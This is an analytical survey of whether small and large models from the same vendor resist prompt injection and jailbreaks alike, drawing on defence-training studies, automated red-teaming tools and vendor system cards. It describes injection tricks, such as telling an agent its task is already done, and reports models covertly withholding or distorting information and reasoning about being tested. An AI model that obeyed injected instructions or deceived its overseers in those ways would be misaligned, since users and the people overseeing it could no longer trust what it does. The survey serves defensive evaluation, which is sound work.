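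A vendor can reuse much of its training material across model tiers. If two models learned from the same examples to ignore hidden instructions, both should be weak against attacks the examples leave out. For instance, if the examples include no malicious calendar invitations, both models could be open to them, even if one resists all other attacks much better. Shared training data is therefore better evidence that two models will fail on the same kinds of attack than that they will fail equally often.

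If a vendor instead trains two models to consult the same written rules before acting, both should improve by a similar proportion, provided both can apply the rules.

Many vendors also use a reward model to score a model's answers during training. Scoring mistakes affect every model trained on those scores. If the reward model gives high scores to replies that obey instructions found in an email, all of those models will learn to obey such instructions.

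A vendor can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. The small model should pick up the larger one's mistakes along with its good behaviour, and add mistakes of its own where it copies badly. A failure in the large model would then reliably predict a failure in the small one, but not the other way round.

Differences in capacity, meaning how much a model can learn and do, could make a smaller model either more or less vulnerable than its larger sibling. The smaller model may lose track of which text came from the user, which makes it easier to fool, but it may also be unable to carry out what the attacker wants. A sibling that gets more safety training should fail less often, provided the extra examples teach it something new.

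Reasoning should also help, because a model that writes out its thinking before it acts has a chance to notice that an instruction came from an email and not from the user. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 at three reasoning settings and got mixed results. In a web-browsing test with 84 attacks, hidden instructions diverted the agent at some point in 44.1% of runs with reasoning off, and in none with low or high reasoning. But in a test with 208 text prompts, attacks succeeded against 1.0% of prompts with reasoning off, 10.6% with low reasoning and 1.0% with high reasoning. OpenAI's service may include safeguards outside the model, so these tests don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, a team that lowers the reasoning setting to save money may change its agent's robustness while using the same model.

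### The same defence training on small and large models

Meta-SecAlign is a recipe that trains a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. The researchers take an ordinary request with some accompanying text and insert an unrelated instruction into the text. In one example, the user asks for a recipe, the text names the dish, and the inserted instruction asks about the origins of yoga. The original model writes one answer to the user's request and another to the inserted instruction, and training then teaches it to prefer the first. It does so by minimising

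$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{r_{\text{wanted}}}{r_{\text{unwanted}}}\right)$$

Here $r_{\text{wanted}}$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the wanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model assigned to it, and $r_{\text{unwanted}}$ is the same ratio for the unwanted answer. Both models receive the text with the inserted instruction. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The loss falls as the wanted answer becomes more likely, and the unwanted one less likely, than under the original model. Each model trains on answers it wrote itself, so models of different sizes don't train on identical data even with the same recipe.

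Chen and colleagues applied the recipe to two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. (B means billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.) They attacked both with a search method that uses the model's internal calculations to revise the attack text up to 500 times for each of 208 prompts. They also trained Alibaba's Qwen3 4B and Qwen3.6 27B and tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks such as banking and travel, with 949 attacks that didn't adapt to the model. The models in each pair differ in generation as well as size.

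| Model | Attack | ASR before training | ASR after training | Reduction in points | Factor by which the odds fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adaptive, text prompts | 87.0% | 20.7% | 66.3 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adaptive, text prompts | 98.1% | 47.1% | 51.0 | 58 |
| Qwen3 4B | Fixed, agent tasks | 3.4% | 0.7% | 2.7 | 5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Fixed, agent tasks | 26.7% | 2.2% | 24.5 | 16 |

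The defence lowered the attack success rate by more percentage points on the 8B Llama model, but it cut the odds of a successful attack by a larger factor on the 70B model. The odds comparison is very imprecise because only 4 of the 208 attacks failed against the untrained 70B model. If the prompts are independent, the factor for the 70B model could be anything from about 0.7 to 7 times the factor for the 8B model, so the defence may well have cut the odds equally on both. After training, attacks succeeded 26 percentage points more often against the 70B model than against the 8B model (95% interval about 18 to 35 points), so a team that tested only the 8B model would have badly underestimated the larger model's vulnerability to this attack.

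Size may not be the only cause, because the researchers also used a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) twice as high for the 70B model and changed another setting. They say they lacked the computing power to tune these settings further.

Against fixed attacks, the two Llama models look much more alike. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 8B model on 420 AgentDojo cases with a standard injection, and the ASR fell from 9.3% before the Meta-SecAlign training to 0.7% after it. Chen and colleagues report a fall from 23.0% to 2.3% for the 70B model, with what appears to be the same injection. The odds of a successful attack therefore fell by a factor of about 14 on the small model and 13 on the large one. The close match is partly luck, because the first factor depends on only 3 successful attacks after training and different teams tested the two models. But a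 team that tested only with fixed attacks would find both models fairly safe and miss the large gap that appears when the attacker adapts.

The harness can strongly affect a comparison of sibling models, as two studies of the same Qwen pair show. In Chen et al.'s test, the untrained 27B model was about eight times as vulnerable as the untrained 4B model. He et al. tested the same two models on AgentDojo with a similar injection and measured nearly equal vulnerability rates, 28.6% for the 27B model and 27.4% for the 4B model. The 27B model's rate was about the same in both studies, but the 4B model's was about eight times as high in He et al.'s test.

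This is partly because Chen and colleagues repeated the user's request after each tool output as a reminder. When He and colleagues tried such a reminder on the 4B model, its ASR fell only to 18.6%, so there must be other causes. The 4B model also completed only 43% of ordinary tasks in the first study, compared with 62% in the second. A model that often fails to use its tools correctly will also often fail to carry out an attacker's instructions, so its low ASR may be due more to poor tool use than to resistance to attacks. If so, a better harness could make a small model both more useful and easier to exploit.

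Among Llama models without the defence training, more capable models were also easier to attack. Chen and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, listed here from worst to best at following instructions. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest ASR on every benchmark in the comparison. A model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following hidden ones. The comparison depends on Meta having trained all three models in similar ways, which outsiders can't check.

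It is unclear how far these results apply to commercial models from the same vendor. Chen and colleagues used about 19,000 training examples, and training the defence took less than half an hour for the 8B model and seven hours for the 70B model. A large vendor can train for far longer, against attacks it finds with its own tools, and may spend most of that effort on its flagship. Its models could therefore be either more or less alike than the two Llamas.

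### Anti-scheming training on o3 and o4-mini

There is one published comparison of commercial models from the same vendor before and after the same safety training, but it concerns a different risk: scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, to reduce scheming in o3 and the smaller o4-mini. They trained both models to read written rules against deception and reason about them before acting.

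OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports how often each model took covert actions, in which it deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate fell after training from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The reduction in percentage points was larger for o3 (12.6, compared with 8.4 for o4-mini), but the odds of a covert action fell by similar factors, about 37 for o3 and 32 for o4-mini. Rounding in the published rates alone could explain the difference between these factors.

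The two models may have improved by about the same proportion because they learned the same rules, or because both got better at recognising tests. OpenAI found that after the training, the models reasoned more often about being evaluated, and that covert behaviour increased when researchers removed such thoughts from the reasoning. In a separate test on conversations that resemble real use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two tests use different methods, and it doesn't give separate figures for each model in the second test. Even so, the effect seems to have carried over better from o3 to o4-mini than from artificial tests to realistic conversations.

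The comparison shows that a vendor can get nearly the same proportional improvement on two model tiers, at least on one set of tests. It provides little evidence about prompt injection, because rules that stop a model from scheming of its own accord may do nothing to stop it from obeying an attacker's instructions.

### What models learn from attack examples

A model can pass a security test by learning a superficial pattern in its training examples. *Meta-SecAlign* builds on the recipe in *SecAlign* (2024), which lists preserved usefulness among the recipe's main advantages and mentions agents as a possible future use. That recipe always put the inserted instruction at the end of the text. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on such examples learned to ignore the last instruction, whatever its source. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the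 trained Llama 70B sometimes gave no response to it.

The security figures alone do not show this problem. When trained with inserted instructions only at the end of the text, the 70B model had an ASR of 0% on AgentDojo but completed just 15.5% of ordinary tasks. When the researchers moved about half of the inserted instructions to the start, the model completed 84.5% of ordinary tasks, with an ASR of only 1.9%. The new version also resisted instructions in places it had not seen in training. On 11,000 news articles, each with 2 to 10 instructions hidden in the middle, the ASR was 52.9% for the untrained model and 0.0% for the trained one.

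If a vendor trains several models on the same flawed examples, they may all learn the same false pattern. They would then have similarly low attack success rates on any test whose attacks fit the pattern, and a team could mistake this for proof that the defence carries over. Testing with attacks that break the pattern, and checking how many ordinary tasks each model still completes, would help expose the problem.

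The side effects of a defence can also vary with the model's size. The original SecAlign recipe lowered the 8B model's score on an instruction-following test from 31.2% to 30.7%, but lowered the 70B model's from 44.2% to 38.7%. The likely reason is that the training answers came from an older and weaker OpenAI model, so imitating them did more harm to the 70B model. A vendor that checked for side effects only on its small model could easily have missed the larger drop.

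When Chen and colleagues trained the 70B Llama on answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, attacks in a test of tool-using agents succeeded 28.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% when they trained it on its own answers. This suggests that a small model may not gain a larger one's resistance just by training on its outputs. However, GPT-5 comes from a different vendor, and the recipe isn't ordinary distillation. A model might learn more easily from another model from the same vendor, whose style is closer to its own.

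The choice of attacks matters as well. A study by He and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared automated tools that attack a model and save every attack that works, so that developers can retrain the model on them. The researchers ran two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained each model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy recorded safe behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward only when it completes the user's task without doing what the attacker wants.

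They then tested the retrained agents on 40 new tasks with three attack methods that neither tool had used. The table gives the number of tasks on which the most successful of the three methods hijacked the agent. The last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own tool.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
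| Qwen3 4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith found more working attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, yet in three of the four setups the agents retrained on its attacks were easier to hijack. He and colleagues think the main reason is repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to keep rewording it, so the agent trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks.

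The evidence that the larger collection was worse is weaker than "three of four" suggests. On Llama, the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 attacks from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer), and the resulting agents differed by only one or two tasks. The only large difference is on Qwen with reinforcement learning, where PISmith had 7,132 attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. Even there, treating the 40 tasks as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −1 to 41 points. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3 4B. The rates would therefore probably be lower on typical tasks.

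PIPETTE collected the most attacks and produced the most robust agents in every setup, so a larger collection isn't harmful in itself. PIPETTE gives its attack tool an extra reward for working attacks that the tricks already in the collection can't explain. The researchers estimated how well each collection explained a set of unseen attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. That fits the idea that variety matters more than quantity, but a language model did the scoring and nobody has checked it against human judgement. The researchers don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

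These tools attack the same model that developers want to protect, which may be the important detail for sibling models. PIPETTE found 8,299 working attacks on Qwen3 4B and 2,112 on Llama 3.1 8B. Those models come from different vendors, but a similar gap could appear between two tiers from one vendor. The tier that resists better at the start would yield fewer working attacks, and so would have fewer examples to learn from. The vendor could truthfully say that it used the same procedure on both models even though their training data had little in common.

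The side effects also differed between the models. Supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 62% to 49% for Qwen and from 40% to 15% for Llama. After this training, both agents were hijacked on 6 of 40 tasks, but Llama's result may be partly due to it doing less of everything. PIPETTE's full method, which also changes how the agent trains, did not reduce either model's usefulness.

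With that full method, the sibling models again had similar ASRs under fixed attacks. The average across five kinds of attack fell from 33.3% to 0.48% on Qwen3 4B and from 17.7% to 0.48% on Qwen3.6 27B. But when attackers could revise their text over about 250 attempts per task, the best attack method still succeeded against the 27B model on 2 of the 40 difficult tasks. He et al. didn't report that test for the 4B model with the full method, so it isn't clear whether the two models would still match.

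### Size and resistance to jailbreaks

Smaller models often do worse than larger ones from the same vendor against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 plain harmful requests, then the same requests inside published jailbreak templates.

| Model | ASR, plain requests | ASR, with templates |
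|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8% | 9.4% |

The gap between models of different sizes depends heavily on the strength of the attack. The smallest and largest Qwen models differ by 10 points with plain requests and by 58 with templates. A team that tested only plain requests might conclude that the small model was slightly worse, even though it fails most of the time under a standard attack.

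On the log-odds scale, the templates had a fairly similar effect on every model. They multiplied the odds of a successful attack by between 5.7 and 18.1, with the largest effect on Qwen2.5 0.5B. A test without the templates therefore ranked the models almost correctly but greatly understated how often they would fail. Pal also found that the slightly larger effect on small models almost disappears if the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of safe replies.

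The two Gemini models are the only commercial models in the study from the same vendor, and they belong to the same generation. With templates, attacks succeeded 4 points more often against Flash, the cheaper model, than against Pro, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 8.4 points. Because that interval includes zero, the study can't show whether Flash was more vulnerable.

Some of the gap could come from compression or other differences in how the models ran, rather than from size, because Pal ran the small open-weight models locally in a compressed form and reached the large ones through hosted services. The judge's verdicts also matched a human checker's less often on the models that failed most. But judge errors alone probably don't explain the gap. Even after Pal subtracted every incoherent reply from the successes, the success rate with templates averaged about 40% for the small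 models (excluding Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini) and about 16% for the large ones.

Larger models are not necessarily more robust either. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had an ASR of 25.4% with templates, while Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion, had 41.0%. Earlier work is also mixed. In the research that Pal reviews, HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark, showed no link between size and robustness within families of 7B to 70B models. In a family of models distilled from DeepSeek, the success rate of one automated attack rose with size, from about 33% at 1.5B to 55% at 32B.

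The jailbreak trend is a poor guide to how an agent will handle hidden instructions, because the untrained Llama models showed the opposite pattern for prompt injection. This may be because resisting the two attacks takes different skills. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing the request, but as He and colleagues point out, an agent under prompt injection has to ignore one part of a document while using the rest to finish the user's task. A large model may have learned to refuse very well and still be too willing to follow instructions in the documents it reads.

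### Whether siblings make the same mistakes

Two models with the same training data or architecture should tend to fail on the same inputs. The largest study of this, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers ordinary errors rather than attacks. It uses multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and ratings of job applicants by 20 models. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, earlier found systematic correlations between models' wrong answers and used them to sort models into groups.

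Kim and colleagues measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, pairs of models agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from different vendors therefore share many mistakes, and the question is how many more are shared by models from the same vendor.

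Coming from the same company added fairly little to the agreement between models. With accuracy held constant, it raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard. On the larger one, where the analysis also accounted for architecture, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture another 7.6. In the ratings of job applicants, the effect of a shared company was not statistically significant.

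More accurate models also agreed more. On the smaller leaderboard, if two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement was about 13.5 points higher, six times the effect of a shared company. On the larger leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, slightly less than a shared company did. Better models seem to make more similar mistakes whoever builds them, so a vendor's small and large models might make less similar mistakes than two flagships from rival vendors.

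These figures can't be converted into an overlap for prompt injection, meaning how often an attack that works on one model also works on its sibling. The study measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. That rate could be high even if the two models were rarely wrong on the same questions.

The results give a reason not to rely on changing vendors to escape a weakness. The older Google model text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

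## Vendors' own reports on their model tiers

Unlike outsiders, vendors can test their commercial models with the safeguards around them switched off, and they know exactly which version they are attacking. They publish some of the results in system cards. Anthropic's system cards are the most useful for comparing tiers because they give rates for several Claude models, and some OpenAI models, against the same attacks.

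### One benchmark, several tiers

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, includes results from an indirect prompt injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI developers. In a competition, people attacked leading models in 28 scenarios, trying to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or move money. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface. The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models.

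The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The October figures come from Anthropic's Transparency Hub.

| Vendor | Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | July |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | July |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | July |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | July |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | July |
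| Meta | Muse Spark | 16.5% | July |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | July |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | July |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | July |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | July |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.0% | October |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.1% | October |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | October |

In the July results, attack success rates range from 2.0% to 5.9% for the Claude models and from 20.0% to 43.9% for the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's range is about six times as wide in percentage points, but at both vendors the attacker's odds of success are about 3.1 times as high against the weakest of these models as against the strongest. Even the weakest Claude model did much better than Sol, so a reader in July could reasonably have concluded that the vendor mattered more than the tier.

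The result for Haiku 4.5 undermines that conclusion. That model was still Anthropic's newest small model in July, since CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* describes it as the predecessor of Haiku 5.5, which came out on 7 October. If a team had moved from Opus 5 to Haiku 4.5 to save money, its rate would have risen from 2.0% to 83.2%, nearly twice Luna's.

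Adding one model, Haiku 4.5, lowers the intraclass correlation (the share of the variance that the vendor accounts for) from about 0.86 to zero. The higher estimate uses the July results for three GPT-5.6 models and four Claude models, counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 once because they are the same model. Both estimates are imprecise because there are only two vendors. Anthropic's October summary also doesn't state whether the set of attacks had changed since July, but no plausible change would make Haiku 4.5 resemble Opus 5.

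Small differences in the table mean much less. Anthropic ran the Claude models without extra safeguards, so the results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ by 0.2 points, are in effect two tests of one model. The benchmark has only 28 scenarios, so the 0.4-point difference between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 could easily be chance. The top-ranked model also changes quickly. Opus 5 was the most robust in July, and Anthropic then described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the same benchmark.

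The choice of attacks strongly affects these rates. The ASR of 1.3% that Dziemian and colleagues found for Haiku 4.5 counts every attempt in their competition, including the many that never worked. At that rate, the chance that at least one of fifteen independent attempts succeeds is about 18%, far below 83.2%. The benchmark uses attacks that had already worked on several models, which is closer to what an attacker copying known tricks would do. This selection also favours weaknesses that models share. An attack that works only on Sonnet would probably not be included, so the benchmark can't show how many such attacks exist.

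### Public endpoints

Anthropic tested other vendors' models through their public endpoints, the services customers use, which may add safeguards. The table therefore compares Claude models without added safeguards to OpenAI and Meta models that may have had them. Any such safeguards would have improved the rivals' results, so they can't explain Anthropic's lead. But the table is incomplete for a buyer comparing finished products, because it leaves out any safeguards Anthropic adds to its own.

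The same uncertainty affects the comparison between OpenAI's tiers. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI runs Sol and Terra with new classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer midway. It doesn't list Luna as having them. The classifiers focus on sensitive subjects such as cyberattacks, so they probably wouldn't flag an instruction to forward an email, but they might flag one to break into a server. Part of the gap between Sol at 20.0% and Luna at 43.9% could therefore come from the classifiers rather than the models.

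### Coding, computer use and browsing

Teams are likely to consider replacing Opus 4.8 with the cheaper Sonnet 5. The benchmark suggests that the switch makes almost no difference to security, with rates of 5.5% and 5.9%. The contest for paid attackers also suggests this, since both models had an ASR of 0.19%. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 gives much higher rates for other models in that contest: 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The attackers didn't know which model they were attacking.

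Three further tests produced very different results. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts on each scenario in the coding test (40 scenarios) and the computer-use test (14 scenarios). For browsing, Anthropic used attacks by professional red-teamers, people whose job is to find weaknesses, with 10 attempts in each of 129 web environments. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first without and then with Anthropic's extra safeguards. All the models used extended thinking.

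| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.82% → 0.46% | 29.7% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% | 3.70% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% | 31.5% → 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 2.25% → 1.46% | 0.93% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% → 2.99% | 12.0% → 6.21% | 50.7% → 1.16% |

Without safeguards, attackers succeeded 34 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5 in the browser, and 23 times as often in coding, even though the two models had seemed interchangeable on the benchmark and in the contest. Switching from Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5 would have made an unprotected browser agent much safer, but a team that had tested only Sonnet 5 and then paid more for Opus 4.8 would have ended up with a much more vulnerable agent.

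A model that resists attacks well in one setting may not do so in another. Mythos 5 was about as robust as Sonnet 5 in coding, but in the browser attackers succeeded against it in 29.7% of attempts and in 71 of the 129 environments, compared with 9 environments for Sonnet 5. The two models have the same generation number, and Sonnet 5 is the cheaper one. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference in robustness.

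In the browser, attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, but the number of environments where they succeeded at least once was similar (11 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5). Opus 5 failed more consistently in the environments where it failed at all. In computer use, every successful attack on Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios, so a team whose agent resembles that scenario would see a much higher rate than the overall 0.54%.

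Turning off thinking can move the rates in either direction. For Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but fell from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. For Sonnet 5, it rose from 2.25% to 6.04% in computer use and barely changed in the other two settings. A team that switches tier and turns off thinking at the same time, a common way to cut costs, can't work out the combined effect from either change alone.

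The attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, including Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic warns that the rate for Sonnet 4.6 isn't directly comparable with the others. This may partly explain the newer models' low coding rates, but it can't explain the gap in the browser, where Anthropic used a different set of attacks.

### A small model that matches its siblings on one test only

In the newer version of Gray Swan's automated test, fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts against Haiku 5.5 succeeded in coding or computer use. The same attacker had succeeded against Haiku 4.5 in 58% of coding attempts and 19% of computer-use attempts. Anthropic describes the Haiku 5.5 results as in line with its most advanced models, so it seems to have brought its smallest tier up to the level of its largest on this test.

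On the benchmark of attacks found by people, Haiku 5.5 still lags behind. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time, compared with 1.0% for Opus 5.5. Nearly all of the difference seems to come from computer use:

| Setting | Haiku 5.5, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Coding | 0.2% |
| Tool use | 4.0% |
| Computer use | 24.4% |

The different attack budgets don't account for this. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed about 1.5% of the time, far below 24.4%. More likely, the automated attacker had learned attacks that worked on older Claude models and Haiku 5.5 had learned to resist them, while the people in the competition had found different ones. Whether Haiku 5.5 is "as robust as" the larger Claude models therefore depends on which test you use.

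For a coding agent, the remaining difference may hardly matter, because a rate of 0.2% leaves little room for Opus 5.5 to do better. For an agent that clicks through websites on a screen, Haiku 5.5 looks like a serious risk without extra protection, and Anthropic says browser use is one of the jobs it built the model for.

### How safeguards change the gap between tiers

In the browser test, safeguards almost removed the differences between models. Anthropic used what it calls auto mode, which combines probes that inspect what the agent reads with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. Attack success rates across the five models ranged from 0.93% to 50.7% without auto mode, and from 0% to 1.16% with it.

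This is good evidence that a strong system-level defence can protect models that would otherwise behave very differently, but it doesn't show that the models are equally safe with the defence. If no attack succeeds in any of 129 environments, the true share of vulnerable environments could still be as high as about 2.3%, so two models that both score zero could differ by that much. The protection comes with Anthropic's products, so a team that builds its own browser agent on Sonnet 4.6 may be much closer to 50.7% than to 1.16% unless it builds a comparable defence.

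The probes had a weaker effect in computer use. They cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 7 to 8 of 14. Sonnet 4.6 improved more, from 12.0% to 6.21%, but remained the most vulnerable of the five models.

In coding, the same probes cut the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 4.7 on Sonnet 4.6 and 3.4 on Sonnet 5, compared with 3.5 and 3.1 on the two Opus models. On Mythos 5 the factor was 1.1. The probes stopped about 3 of some 36 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, and attackers succeeded in more scenarios with the probes (11 of 40) than without them (8 of 40). The true effect on Mythos 5 could be larger, because these counts are small and the attempts within a scenario are not independent. But we would expect this pattern if the attacks that succeed against Mythos 5 are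 mostly subtle ones that the probes also miss. In that case, a vendor that measured its probes on the two Opus models and assumed a threefold reduction everywhere would overestimate the protection on its most capable tier.

### Three tests, three rankings of OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI also publishes its own prompt injection scores for Sol, Terra and Luna, and they don't match the Gray Swan order. All three models resisted at least 99.9% of known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and services such as email, so that test no longer separates them. On a harder test covering search and function calls, the failure rates were 9.0% for Sol, 5.4% for Terra and 10.3% for Luna.

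In August, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it trained to invent new attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest of the three models.

| Test | Most robust | Middle | Least robust |
|---|---|---|---|
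| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | Sol (20.0%) | Terra (30.4%) | Luna (43.9%) |
| OpenAI's search and function calls | Terra (5.4%) | Sol (9.0%) | Luna (10.3%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Luna (2.94%) | Terra (3.32%) | Sol (3.77%) |

The GPT-Red differences are under one point, and without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether they are due to chance. The safest reading of OpenAI's own tests is that the three tiers are about equally robust. This makes it harder to explain why Luna fails more than twice as often as Sol in the Gray Swan result.

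One possible cause is computer use, which is part of the Gray Swan benchmark and accounted for most of Haiku 5.5's failures. If Luna has the same weakness, OpenAI's tests of connectors and function calls would miss it. Alternatively, Luna may be worse at carrying out an attacker's more complicated instructions, which would lower its rate against GPT-Red for reasons unrelated to security. OpenAI reports in the same card that its larger models are better than Terra and Luna at completing complex tasks without overwriting the user's data. Rates by setting for each tier, like those Anthropic gives for Haiku 5.5, would help settle the question.

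The two tests also give different results across generations. On the search and function-call test, the failure rate fell from 30.3% for GPT-5.4 to 9.0% for Sol, a much larger change than any difference between the three tiers. On the Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Sol score almost the same, while the differences between tiers are large. A team comparing the risk of moving to a cheaper tier with the risk of staying on an old generation would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

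### Alignment scores are a poor substitute

Vendors also rate their models on alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. These ratings are not a reliable general guide to safety. Anthropic reports in its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* that Haiku 4.5 compares favourably with the larger Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 on many alignment measures, but the model later failed the Gray Swan benchmark 83.2% of the time.

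Anthropic rates Sonnet 5 as less aligned than recent Opus and Mythos models, yet attackers found it much harder to hijack in the browser than Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5. The ranking also varies between alignment tests. Sonnet 5 did better than every other Claude model in the comparison on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will state something it believes to be false.

This makes sense given how Anthropic measures alignment. It ran about 2,900 sessions per model for Sonnet 5 and the models it was compared with. In these sessions, one AI model played out scenarios with the model under test, and another scored the results. Many of the scenarios concern misuse, deception or reckless actions. A model could behave well in all of them and still fail to detect that an instruction came from a web page.

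The audit's investigator and judge were both Claude models, so they may share blind spots with the models they tested. Sonnet 5 also mentioned that it might be being tested in 6% of runs of Anthropic's most realistic evaluation, significantly more often than earlier models. Opus 5 did so less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5. If models behave better when they detect signs of a test, some of the difference between tiers could come from how readily they detect those signs. Anthropic has so far found that this has only modest effects on behaviour.

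### Missing figures

The cheapest models tend to get the least testing, although they are the ones that teams switch to. Neither the Sonnet 5 card nor the Opus 5 card includes a Haiku model in its coding, computer-use or browser results, although Haiku 4.5 was on sale throughout. Anthropic also ran fewer alignment evaluations on Sonnet 5 than on Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, reasoning that Sonnet 5 was not at the frontier. That makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because a weaker model is usually less of a threat, but a weaker model can easily be worse at resisting attacks.

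Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI similarly replayed real conversations to estimate how often the model would produce forbidden content, but only for Sol. The GPT-5.6 card has no equivalent forecast for Terra or Luna.

For the 5.5 generation, Anthropic's online summaries give prompt injection rates for Haiku and Opus, but the Sonnet 5.5 summary has none and refers readers to the full system card. The earlier results give little reason to assume that Sonnet's rate falls between 1.0% and 7.1%. In the browser test, Sonnet 5 did better than all the models above it.

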